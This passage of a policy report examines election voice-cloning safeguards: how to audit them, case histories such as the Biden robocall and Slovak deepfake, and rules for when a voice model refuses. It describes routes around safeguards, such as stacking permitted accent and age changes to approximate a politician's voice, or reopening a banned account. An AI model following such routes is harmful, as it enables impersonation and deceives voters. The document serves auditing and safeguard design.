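The test would also separate people the company claims to protect from people it doesn't. If a tool allows a clone of a listed senator's voice, its matching has failed, but if it allows a clone of a mayoral candidate who was never listed, the matching may be fine and the list too short. An outside group usually can't see the list, so the company would need to confirm afterwards, in confidence, which of the tested people were on it.

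Language needs a separate test, because the 2024 results can't show whether it affects blocking. ElevenLabs missed Macron, von der Leyen and Breton because its list of blocked voices then covered only US and UK candidates, as Proof News reported a month later. Von der Leyen speaks German, French and English, so if she is now on the list, auditors could upload recordings of her in all three languages. If the tool blocked only the English recording, language would be the likely cause.

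Auditors should also look beyond the most visited English-language sites. A ranking of those sites would not include the Turkish system that Saygili and colleagues built, for example.

The table gives one possible design, in which each upload is a different person's voice. The last column shows how high the true error rate could still be, with 95% confidence, if the audit found no errors in that group.

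| Group | Uploads | Right outcome | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known politicians and performers on the list | 300 | Block | 1% |
| Local candidates the company says it protects | 100 | Block | 3% |
| Listed politicians speaking a second language | 60 | Block | 5% |
| Volunteers cloning their own voices | 300 | Allow | 1% |
| Volunteers who sound like a public figure | 60 | Allow, if necessary after review | 5% |

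The 820 uploads would take about 68 hours per company at five minutes each, which a large advocacy group could manage. Finding 60 volunteers who sound like someone famous would probably be the hardest part.

The script for these tests should be harmless, such as a sentence about the weather. The 2024 study used only damaging statements, so a tool might have refused because of the words rather than the voice, as Invideo AI first did with the bomb threats. Auditors can test script filters separately by using a preset voice to read a false voting date.

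The auditor should test political parody and authorised clones as a separate group, because companies disagree about whether to allow them. For this group, the auditor should score each company against its own published rules, and say so when the rules are too vague to score against.

### What a clean result proves

If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

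$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If auditors upload 60 listed voices and the tool blocks them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. On a list of 1,000 people, that would leave 50 unprotected. A single failure raises that upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 8% in this example.

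For the 25 blocked tests at ElevenLabs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. But those tests covered only five voices. The rule overstates the limit for a sample of five, so the exact formula is better, and it gives 45%. The company's real failure rate for comparable US and UK politicians was presumably much lower, but five voices are too few to prove it.

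It takes fewer tests to show that a safeguard fails than to show that it holds. In 2024, Speechify allowed the voices of all eight politicians tested to be cloned, and by the same reasoning its true failure rate for similar figures was at least 69%.

The rule also limits what outsiders can learn about wrongly blocked customers. In the earlier example with a 1,000-person list and a strict threshold, the software flagged about one innocent upload in 10,000. To show that a real service matches that rate, auditors would have to test 30,000 volunteers and find no false blocks. With 300 volunteers, they could only detect much worse performance, such as the 1% rate that the looser threshold produced. Only the provider handles enough uploads to measure a rate as low as one in 10,000.

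All these bounds assume that the tested voices are a fair sample of the people the claim covers. Auditors should draw names at random, for instance from the official list of candidates, instead of picking the politicians they think of first.

### Repeated attempts and separate scores

Someone who wants to fake a candidate's voice will try again after a refusal. As with consent checks, if each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Repetition adds little against a voice match, which should give the same answer each time for the same file, but a language model's refusals vary more. An audit should therefore repeat each refused request, perhaps ten times, and report the success rate after one attempt and after ten.

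Tests should score blocking and quality separately. The blocking score records whether the tool delivered any audio and, if it didn't, whether it stopped the customer at the upload, the script or the output. For the quality score, listeners should judge only the delivered clips, without knowing which are fake. The two researchers who scored each clip in 2024 knew they were listening to fakes and whose voice to expect.

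A listening test needs genuine recordings mixed in as a control. Tang and Groh found that people often doubt that two real recordings of one speaker come from the same person, and without a control an auditor could mistake that doubt for evidence of a poor clone. The test also needs more than two judges, because in the same research a majority of listeners heard the clone as a different person in 26% of 400 pairs, and listeners split evenly in another 16%.

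The clone ratings, with about ten judgments per pair, had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 means that two groups of listeners would rank the pairs identically. Ratings of real recordings, with about 40 judgments per pair, had a reliability of 0.87. The number of listeners probably explains most of the difference, so an audit should aim for about 40 per clip, though fewer may be enough for a president whom everyone recognises.

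Chatbots aren't a good substitute for these listeners. In tests for the Brennan Center between February and August 2026, most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

### Permission and repetition

Auditors have to break a company's rules to find out whether it enforces them. ElevenLabs counts failed attempts as violations, so it could close an auditor's account after the first few uploads. Brookman notes that existing laws often impede good-faith research, and Consumer Reports has asked policymakers to change them. A company could promise in advance not to penalise an audit. The auditors would still need to keep their accounts secret from the company, because otherwise it could check those accounts more strictly than everyone else's.

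Testers also need to handle the fakes carefully. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not publish its full set of recordings, but gave them to selected journalists and offered to share them on request. This makes the scoring a little harder for others to check, but it is the right choice for a convincing clip of a president announcing bomb threats. Using the harmless scripts suggested above would mostly avoid the problem.

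An audit goes out of date whenever a company changes its model or its list of blocked names. The Brennan Center repeated part of its 2026 work in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that, across the six image generators retested, only one company showed real safety improvements. Voice auditors could use the same method, though the image results don't apply to voices. They could keep one set of voices and scripts fixed to measure change, and add a new set each time so that a company can't pass by blocking only the names in the last report. The best time for a voice audit is probably about two months before an election, when most candidates are known and the company still has time to add any it missed.

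## What political audio fakes show about the safeguards

Audits test safeguards with invented attempts. Real political fakes show what people managed to release, but they provide little evidence about the safeguards. Among the best-known cases since 2023, investigators traced only the Biden robocall to a particular company's tool. In the others, outsiders can't tell whether a provider's check failed or the maker used software without checks.

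### The Biden robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, ordered the call. He was also working for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Phillips' campaign had paid Kramer $259,946 in two months to help get Phillips on the ballot in other states. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) found no evidence that the campaign had told Kramer to make or send the fake.

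The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the job from emails and text messages. On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked the company Voice Broadcasting to make about 25,000 automated calls on Sunday evening. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to the magician, Paul Carpenter, and by 10:13 he had two versions of the audio. Carpenter told NBC News that making the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1.

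Kramer also chose a false caller ID number. He wanted one from New Hampshire because people there would be more likely to answer. Biden wasn't on the ballot, so a local group was asking voters to write in his name. Kramer found the group's treasurer in federal campaign filings and used that person's number. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the vote, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. Early news reports put the total above 20,000.

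The false number helped expose the fake within minutes. At about 6:17 p.m. a man who had received the call phoned the treasurer to ask about it, and the treasurer received ten more calls by 8 p.m. The treasurer began correcting the message that evening and told the state attorney general's office the next morning. The White House confirmed that day that the call was fake, so voters could learn the truth before the polls opened. The fake would probably have taken longer to expose if Kramer had used an anonymous number.

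At the time, ElevenLabs required a payment card for cloning but had no list of protected voices. Carpenter said he believed Kramer worked for the people Carpenter was imitating, including Senator Lindsey Graham, whose voice Carpenter had faked for two earlier jobs. If he did believe this, he could have ticked a consent box in good faith. Requiring Biden himself to read a fresh phrase would have stopped the clone whether or not the customer was honest.

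The script would have been harder to catch. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and said their votes would make a difference then, "not this Tuesday". It gave the correct day for the primary, so a filter looking for false voting dates would not have flagged it.

### How investigators found the tool

ElevenLabs' own classifier missed the robocall at first. Murphy and colleagues ran a recording obtained from the attorney general's office through the tool, which gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs.

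Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, filtered out noise and silence, analysed the 39-second clip in 155 quarter-second segments, and compared the result with 122 text-to-speech systems. On 25 January, four days after the calls, *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) reported a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". Pindrop gave the reporters its cleaned-up recording, which raised the classifier's score from 2% to 84%.

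ElevenLabs reports 80% recall for its classifier on unmodified files, but a recorded phone call is far from unmodified. A newsroom that had stopped at the first result might have ruled out ElevenLabs as the source. PolitiFact also tried four detection tools on the robocall and quoted an expert, Subrahmanian, who said he couldn't recommend any audio detector.

Pindrop had a commercial interest in finding an answer, and its wording did not rule out a related system. Carpenter later supplied better evidence when he showed NBC News what he said was the original file and a notice that ElevenLabs had closed his account. ElevenLabs had banned him on 26 January, three days after the primary. When he demonstrated his method to NBC a month later, using a reporter's voice, he called the closed account his previous one, so he had apparently opened another.

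Phone records identified the customer before the audio did. An industry group traced some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, which named Life Corporation as its source. Life named Kramer as the client in a subpoena response dated 7 February. The public learned his name on 23 February, when Carpenter went to NBC. According to Fortune (2024), Kramer had planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary the next day.

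### Fines, an acquittal and a lawsuit

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was serious. If Kramer had used his own number, this penalty wouldn't have applied, though he could still have broken the separate rules on artificial voices.

Lingo had given the calls the highest trust rating for caller ID without trying to check the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine and settled for $1 million. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement requires Lingo to verify each customer's identity and line of business using independent records, and lets it give the top rating only to calls from numbers it issued itself. A cloning service could make a similar identity check, but the phone company's check has a clearer purpose because a caller either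 has the right to use a number or doesn't.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025. According to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't cover the primary, because the national party hadn't sanctioned it. They also pointed out that the message never named Biden and that he wasn't a declared candidate in the state.

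Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so it is unclear which argument persuaded them. But the defence found a weakness in rules that protect "candidates". A provider can avoid this weakness by protecting the person, whether or not his name is on a particular ballot.

The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer, who didn't respond and lost by default. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that his acquittal didn't protect him, because the civil claims relied on different statutes and a lower standard of proof. The magistrate judge calculated $2,500 in damages for each voter and tripled it because Kramer had acted knowingly. In November 2025 the court ordered him to pay the resulting $22,500 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he refused to pay this or the FCC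 fine.

Voice Broadcasting and Life settled and acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the lawsuit, and the FCC penalised only Kramer and Lingo.

Nobody seems to have measured the call's effect on turnout. The three voters who sued had all recognised it as fake and voted anyway, but people who sue over a robocall are not typical of those who receive one. Biden won the primary by more than 50,000 votes, so the result would have been the same even if every call had kept one of his supporters at home.

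### Recordings of Šimečka, Starmer and Khan

A more damaging fake spread in Slovakia four months earlier, two days before the election of 30 September 2023. In the recording, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the vote. WIRED's *Slovakia’s Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023) describes them apparently discussing buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the conversation had never happened.

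Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced its spread on 28 September.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it to his Telegram channel from a private account |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work |
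| About 16:00 | Slovak police warn the public about AI fakes |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is not authentic |

AFP published a fact-check seven hours after the Facebook post, which was quick, especially as its fact-checker knew of no reliable and affordable detector. He consulted experts and pointed to unnatural intonation in the recording. Facebook labelled the video as false that day. But Slovakia restricts election coverage in the last two days before a vote, which made it harder for the party and the press to respond.

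Neither the tool nor its user is publicly known. The clip has been traced only as far as the private Telegram account, and a data analyst couldn't tell how the voices were made. Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023), updated in March 2024, welcomed a Slovak prosecutor's decision to investigate.

A protected-voice list would probably not have helped. ElevenLabs didn't introduce its list until five months later, and the first version wouldn't have covered Slovaks. The fake needed two voices, so blocking either would have spoiled it, but few companies would think to list a Slovak newspaper reporter. A live consent check would have covered both voices.

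The sound was poor, and whoever made the video added subtitles. A strict listening test might have rated the audio unconvincing, but the video still got more than 100,000 views.

Two days earlier in the campaign, there had been another fake, in which a clone of Šimečka's voice promised to raise beer prices by 70% to 100%, according to the AI Incident Database. Meta left some other voice imitations online because they carried a disclaimer and it regarded them as satire.

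In Britain, on the first day of Labour's annual conference, 8 October 2023, a clip posted on X had Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, swearing at his staff. It had more than a million views within days. Labour denied that it was real, and politicians from both main parties condemned it. That November, another clip had Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, belittling the Remembrance weekend and saying that a pro-Palestinian march should take priority.

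The Metropolitan Police concluded the Khan clip was not a crime. Khan later said it had almost caused serious disorder. Far-right protesters clashed with police that weekend, but the march had already been a national controversy for days, so it is hard to say how much the clip contributed. The first version of ElevenLabs' list came three months later and would have covered Starmer, because he was a candidate for prime minister, but not Khan, who was a mayor.

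### Did the Slovak recording change the result?

Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and some commentators called the election the first to be swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) call this reductive in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, pointing to years of pro-Russian propaganda, sympathy for Russia and a collapse of trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

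The argument that the recording had a decisive effect relied partly on exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. The recording also came out two days before the vote, so anyone it had put off Šimečka would have voted accordingly before speaking to an exit pollster. A gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore evidence of bad polling and almost no evidence about the recording's effect.

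Fico's party finished about 148,000 votes ahead. To account for that lead, the fake would have had to switch about 74,000 voters from Šimečka to Fico or keep about 148,000 Šimečka voters at home. Either seems very unlikely, because the fake had a little over 100,000 counted views, some of them repeats and many by followers of pro-Russian politicians, though that count leaves out chain emails and private messages.

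*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues the opposite, that the audio played a key role by energising disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative because of a lack of data. A fake could in principle bring out new Fico voters as well as put off Šimečka's, and nobody can rule out a small effect of either kind. To measure such an effect, researchers would have needed to interview the same voters before and after 28 September and find out who had heard the recording.

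Well-known politicians spread the fake, which is De Nadal and Jančárik's most useful point for platforms. Marček's posts alone got about 50,000 views, and he still hadn't taken the video down six weeks later.

### Calls to officials instead of voters

Two impersonations in 2025 targeted a handful of powerful people. In May, news outlets reported that someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, had contacted senators, governors and business executives, some of whom heard a voice that sounded like hers. In June, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, leaving voicemails for at least two of them.

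The State Department warned its diplomats about the Rubio messages in early July, about two weeks after they began, and the press reported them a few days later. US officials described the attempt as unsophisticated and unsuccessful. No company has publicly said that its tool made either voice. Even the use of AI is hard to confirm in the Wiles calls, because a phone call leaves no audio to analyse unless someone records it.

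A script filter is nearly useless against a private message that impersonates an official, because the words can be as ordinary as "Please call me back on Signal" and only the voice is fake. Public fact-checking doesn't help either, since the public never hears the message. The best defence is for the recipient to call the official's office on a known number.

The Wiles case also shows the limits of listing politicians. She has never held elected office, so ElevenLabs' 2024 ban on mimicking candidates and elected officials didn't mention people like her. The company's 2026 description includes public officials like her.

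Ordinary donors are targets too. The FBI warned in October 2026 that scammers use AI-generated voices, images and messages to impersonate candidates and campaigns. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, describes fraudulent requests for donations and a supposed investment pool that pays out if the candidate wins. The warning updates one from 2024. The article gives no number of cases or losses, so it doesn't show how common cloned voices are in these frauds. A provider's script filter might catch the investment pitch, but it would struggle to catch a plain request for $25 because real candidates make the same request.

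### Advertisements in the 2026 campaigns

Several of the fakes in the 2026 campaigns were political advertisements, so whether the audience understood that they were fake mattered more than who had made them. In Massachusetts, a radio advertisement used a synthetic version of Governor Maura Healey's voice. Any label on a radio advertisement has to be spoken, so someone who tunes in halfway through may miss it.

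In Texas, the Republican Senate nominee Ken Paxton released a realistic advertisement with an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. The fake Talarico delivered remarks on sex, God and Christianity that the real Talarico had largely made. According to Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, the campaign changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. Such an advertisement is harder to debunk than an invented confession because a voter who looks up the quotation will find something close to it.

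Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on the quotations alone. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor said that people may still feel negative emotions about a politician after recognising that an advertisement is synthetic. If she is right, a label reduces the deception but doesn't remove all of the damage. Neither comment measures the advertisement's effect on Talarico's support.

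Eight days before the Los Angeles mayoral election, Seedorff (2026) reported in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* that Raman's campaign had filed ethics complaints against a super PAC over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on a race but may not coordinate with a candidate.

Advertisements like these violate the written policy of any provider that bans campaigning or cloned candidates, as ElevenLabs did in 2024. The ban would also be easier than usual to enforce, because campaigns publish their advertisements and generally have to disclose who paid for them.

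### When the evidence is a denial

Sometimes the only person calling a clip fake is the person it embarrasses. On 3 December 2026, a 23-second recording appeared on a social media page about crime in Los Angeles. In it, a voice like Mayor Karen Bass's said that the city could "afford to lose a few gardeners and cooks" because more illegal immigrants would replace them. Bass called the clip fake and AI-generated the next day, according to Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026).

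Bass may well be right that the clip is AI-generated. But MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) cites no forensic analysis, and the local activist who shared the clip said that several AI tools had confirmed it as authentic. Given how the ElevenLabs classifier performed on the Biden call, the activist's claim deserves little weight. A missing watermark wouldn't prove much either. The clip starts in the middle of a sentence, so the best evidence would be a longer recording or the name of the event, and anyone who says the clip is real should be able to say where Bass was speaking.

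Bass had less than a day to respond before the conservative site RedState reported on her silence. *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners* (Weiss, 2026), published on the morning of 4 December, presented the clip as "alleged audio". A politician in this position has to deny the clip quickly, but people can't tell from a quick denial whether it is true.

Politicians have also denied recordings that were probably real. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said two leaked clips of him criticising his own party were fabricated. Analysts consulted by journalists couldn't reach a firm conclusion on the first but judged the second authentic.

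People other than the speaker can also falsely claim that a real recording is fake. In September 2026 a community note on X, a correction written by users, called a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising Bass and Governor Gavin Newsom fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) found the original upload from the summer of 2025, and six detection tools rated it as real. News outlets had also reported his remarks in 2025. Those reports are much stronger evidence than the detector results, because they were published before the video could have been faked in 2026.

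Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries less about people being fooled by AI media than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. These cases are too few to show which is more common, but they give providers a reason to answer questions about disputed clips. If ElevenLabs searched its logs and found the sentences from the Bass recording, that would settle the argument, but if it found nothing, the clip could still have come from another tool.

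### Where a provider could have acted

The table lists each case against the six points at which someone can intervene. The Biden row describes what happened. In the other rows, the first four columns are judgements about what could have worked if the maker used a hosted service. Nobody has established that the makers in those cases did.

| Case | Account opening | Voice creation | Script | Output | Release | Tracing |
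|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | Payment card didn't deter the maker | No protected-voice list yet | Not blocked | No block | Phone company vouched for a false number | Tool named in four days, account closed in five |
| Šimečka and Tódová | Little use | Live consent check; a list only if it had Slovak names | Could flag vote-buying | Same gap as the list | Facebook labelled it that day | Led only to a private account |
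| Starmer and Khan | Little use | Consent check or list | Might flag the swearing | Check for listed voices | Platform could label the clips | No tool named |
| Wiles and Rubio | Little use | Consent check, or a list that includes officials | Almost no use | Check for listed voices | Private messages, so recipients must verify | No tool named |
| Healey and Talarico advertisements | Could identify a campaign as the customer | Ban on cloning candidates | Could flag campaigning | Check for listed voices | Broadcaster or platform could require a label | Less needed, as sponsors are public |
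| Bass clip, if fake | Little use | Consent check, or a list that includes mayors | Could flag the remarks on immigrants | Check for listed voices | Page shared it as genuine | No tool named |

Only the voice-creation column has a plausible remedy in every row. Most of those remedies depend either on a live consent check, which protects a Slovak reporter as well as a president, or on a much longer list than the one ElevenLabs started with. None of them would affect someone running an open-weight model at home.

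### Why incidents can't show how often safeguards work

A blocked cloning attempt doesn't become a public incident. If ElevenLabs stopped a hundred people from cloning Biden's voice last year, there were no recordings from those attempts for voters to hear or journalists to write about. A list of famous fakes therefore includes only failures, and would look bad even if the safeguards nearly always worked.

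Let *N* be the number of attempts, *b* the share that safeguards block, and *v* the share of the remaining fakes that become publicly known. The expected number of public incidents is

$$I=N(1-b)v$$

Only *I* is visible. Each row below gives the same 12 incidents.

| Attempts | Share blocked | Share of the rest that becomes known | Public incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 100% | 12 |
| 1,200 | 90% | 10% | 12 |
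| 12,000 | 99% | 10% | 12 |
| 12,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 12 |

These figures are invented, but they show that a dozen incidents could occur with excellent safeguards or with none. A fall in incidents from one election to the next would be just as ambiguous, because safeguards might have improved, fewer people might have tried, or reporters might have stopped treating each fake as news.

The known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Reporters pay most attention to national figures and the last days of a campaign. A fake recording of a mayor in a town without a newspaper may never enter any database, and a fake that fools everyone would be counted as real. Someone blocked by one company can also make the fake with another tool, which adds to the number of public fakes even though the first company's check worked.

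A single incident can still show where a particular defence failed. The robocall showed that ElevenLabs had no effective block on the US president's voice in January 2024, even if safeguards stopped other fakes that the public never heard about.

Providers could supply much of the missing information, but they have published very little. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden in the month before the 2024 election. That figure covers only images, and it doesn't show how many such requests succeeded or how many of the refused requests were harmless. ElevenLabs has given no comparable count for voices. The closest is an estimate by its chief executive, quoted by Murphy and colleagues, that 99% of the uses it was seeing in January 2024 were positive. Customers had generated roughly 100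 years of audio in the previous 12 months, so if the other 1% of uses produced 1% of that audio, they produced about a year of speech.

A count of blocked uploads is much more informative alongside a count of misses. Suppose a company blocks 950 attempts to clone listed people in a year, and later finds 50 more clones of them through complaints, watermark checks and searches of its stored voices. Its block caught at most 95% of the attempts, because there may be other clones it never found. The company should count people as well as uploads, because one customer who tries to clone the same senator 200 times would greatly inflate the count of blocked uploads.

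## Writing the rules for when a model should refuse

A company can count its misses and wrongful refusals only after it has written down which requests it should refuse. Most usage policies are too vague for that. Microsoft prohibits AI-generated audio that "deceptively" fakes a candidate's voice, and LANDR prohibits copying a voice in a way "intended to deceive" people about whether AI made the audio. A lawyer can apply those words after a clip has caused trouble, but an engineer has to set the rule before the clip exists, and a request rarely shows what the user intends.

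The best-known attempt to write rules for the model itself is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Under its voice rule, a model that can speak should use only the preset voice that the user or developer selected, but it may vary its tone, pace and vocabulary as much as a human could. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers can override rules at this level. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the voice rule.

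That rule leaves a gap for impressions. A good human impressionist can vary his voice until he sounds like the president, so an impression arguably stays within the permitted range. OpenAI also considers it a mistake for the model to refuse to speak in a Mexican accent, and gives an example in which it speaks as an old lady. A user could ask for a Brooklyn accent, then an older voice, then some hoarseness, and get close to Bernie Sanders through requests that are each acceptable. OpenAI could close the gap by adding a sentence that forbids the model from combining such changes to sound like a particular person.

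### Consent, lists or context

The strictest position is to refuse every imitation of an identifiable person unless the provider has verified that person's consent. Hugging Face built its consent gate on this rule. OpenAI applied a version of it to Voice Engine, its 2024 cloning model, by requiring the companies that tested the model to get the original speaker's explicit approval, according to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. OpenAI's *Service terms* extend the rule to voices designed from written descriptions, which customers may not use to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. This applies even when the description leaves out the person's name, a case that the voice guide's ban on naming people doesn't cover.

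Actors pushed OpenAI towards the same rule for video. Users of its Sora app had made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston, who took the matter to his union. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI promised to let everyone decide whether and how others could simulate them. But OpenAI only required users who uploaded pictures of people to attest that those people had agreed, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

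The best argument for the consent rule is that it depends on a fact, whether the person consented, and applies in the same way to a president, a Slovak reporter and a nurse. The provider doesn't have to recognise voices or guess motives. But the rule lets politicians block jokes made in their own voices, and people can get around it with a convincing fake of the consent recording.

A second group of policies blocks voice cloning only for people at high risk. ElevenLabs does this with its no-go voices, in addition to requiring consent. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* went further and banned all politicians' voices, even with consent, but Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* has since replaced it.

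A list of protected public figures applies the strictest rules where a single fake can do the most damage, and almost no customers notice it. It still works when an impostor has faked a consent recording. Its weakness is that it doesn't protect people who aren't on it, such as most mayors.

The third option is to judge each request by its content and context. ElevenLabs did this in January 2024, when it allowed obvious parody. OpenAI's general terms similarly prohibit using someone's voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The argument for this approach is that deception causes the harm, so a comedy sketch and a deceptive robocall should be treated differently even if they use the same voice. It is also the only one of the three approaches that can block a request for a preset voice to read out a false voting date.

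The best reason to doubt that a model can make this judgement is that it has access only to the current conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the user's intent and what will happen to the output can rarely be determined from that.

The three approaches work better together. A customer should need a person's consent to copy their voice, and the model should refuse certain content in any voice. The list is most useful for deciding whose consent needs extra proof.

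### The decision table

Five questions are enough to sort requests if each has a fixed set of answers and a designated part of the system to answer it.

| Question | Answers | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a particular person identifiable? | Yes, if the request names someone, includes a recording of them or describes them closely enough to single them out | Name filter, language model and voice match |
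| Has the provider verified consent? | Yes, only if the consent system has a record of it. For people on the protected-voice list, an employee must also confirm it with their office | Consent system |
| Does the output aim to sound like them? | Yes for clones, impressions and descriptions of their voice. No for a preset voice speaking normally | Request classifier and output check |
| What does the script say? | *Banned*: voter suppression, scams, threats, invented endorsements. *Commentary*: obvious satire, or the person's real words, including in translation. *Other*: everything else | Text classifier |
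| How will it reach listeners? | *Public*: a post, broadcast or exhibition. *Direct*: a call, voicemail or private message, or unknown | Product settings |

The answers lead to one of five actions. "Marking" here means a spoken or on-screen notice that the voice is AI-generated. Every clip, marked or not, should carry the provider's usual inaudible watermark.

| Identifiable? | Consent? | Aims to sound like them? | Script | Delivery | Action |
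|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Any | Banned | Any | Refuse |
| No | Any | Any | Commentary or other | Any | Generate |
| Yes | Any | No | Commentary or other | Public | Generate |
| Yes | Any | No | Commentary or other | Direct | Generate with marking |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Commentary or other | Public | Generate with marking |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Commentary or other | Direct | Send to review |
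| Yes | No | Yes | Commentary | Public | Send to review |
| Yes | No | Yes | Commentary | Direct | Offer a voice that doesn't imitate |
| Yes | No | Yes | Other | Any | Offer a voice that doesn't imitate |

The five questions have 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations of answers, and each falls in exactly one row. When a customer has consent but wants to make calls or send private messages, an employee should review the project once, not every clip. Someone like Joyce Esser, who speaks through her clone at home, should get a standing approval with no spoken notice, because disclaimers would interrupt everyday conversation.

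The conversational model shouldn't decide whether consent exists. A user can claim to be the senator whose voice she wants to clone, or attach a letter of permission. By default, OpenAI gives no authority to instructions in attachments and quoted text, and the same principle should apply here. The model should treat the letter as an unverified claim and keep refusing until the consent system confirms permission. Developers shouldn't be able to switch off the consent requirement in the system prompt, but they can safely control smaller matters, such as which alternative voice the model offers.

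### Eight requests

The next table compares the three approaches with the decision table, assuming that the provider has listed everyone concerned, the clips are for public release, and only the candidate and the dead leader's estate have given permission.

| Request | Consent rule | List rule | Context rule | Decision table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False voting instruction in a preset voice | Generate | Generate | Refuse | Refuse |
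| Labelled satire in a governor's voice | Refuse | Refuse | Generate | Review |
| A candidate's own message in five languages | Generate | Refuse | Generate | Generate with marking |
| A dead president's voice reading his real speech | Refuse | Refuse | Generate | Review |
| A dead leader's voice endorsing a candidate | Generate | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A foreign minister's interview, dubbed in her own voice | Refuse | Refuse | Generate | Review |
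| Harmless script in a voice described to fit one senator | Refuse | Refuse if the output check finds a match | Generate | Offer another voice |
| Speech in a politician's style, read in a preset voice | Generate | Generate | Generate | Generate |

The three approaches produce the same result only for the last request. Imitating a politician's writing style is ordinary parody or speechwriting, and no listener will mistake a stock voice for hers. If the customer wanted to deliver the speech by phone, the table would also require a spoken notice.

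Consent and lists are irrelevant to a ban on false voting instructions because nobody's voice has been copied. The ban has to cover more than wrong dates, since the Biden robocall gave the right date, and it should include false claims about what happens to people who vote.

A blocklist without exceptions would stop a candidate from using her own cloned voice to address Vietnamese-speaking voters in their language. OpenAI allows political content for a broad audience but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular group. That rule permits a faithful translation but not a Spanish version with an added passage meant to frighten immigrants. The notice should disclose that AI translated the speech, or voters may conclude that the candidate speaks Vietnamese.

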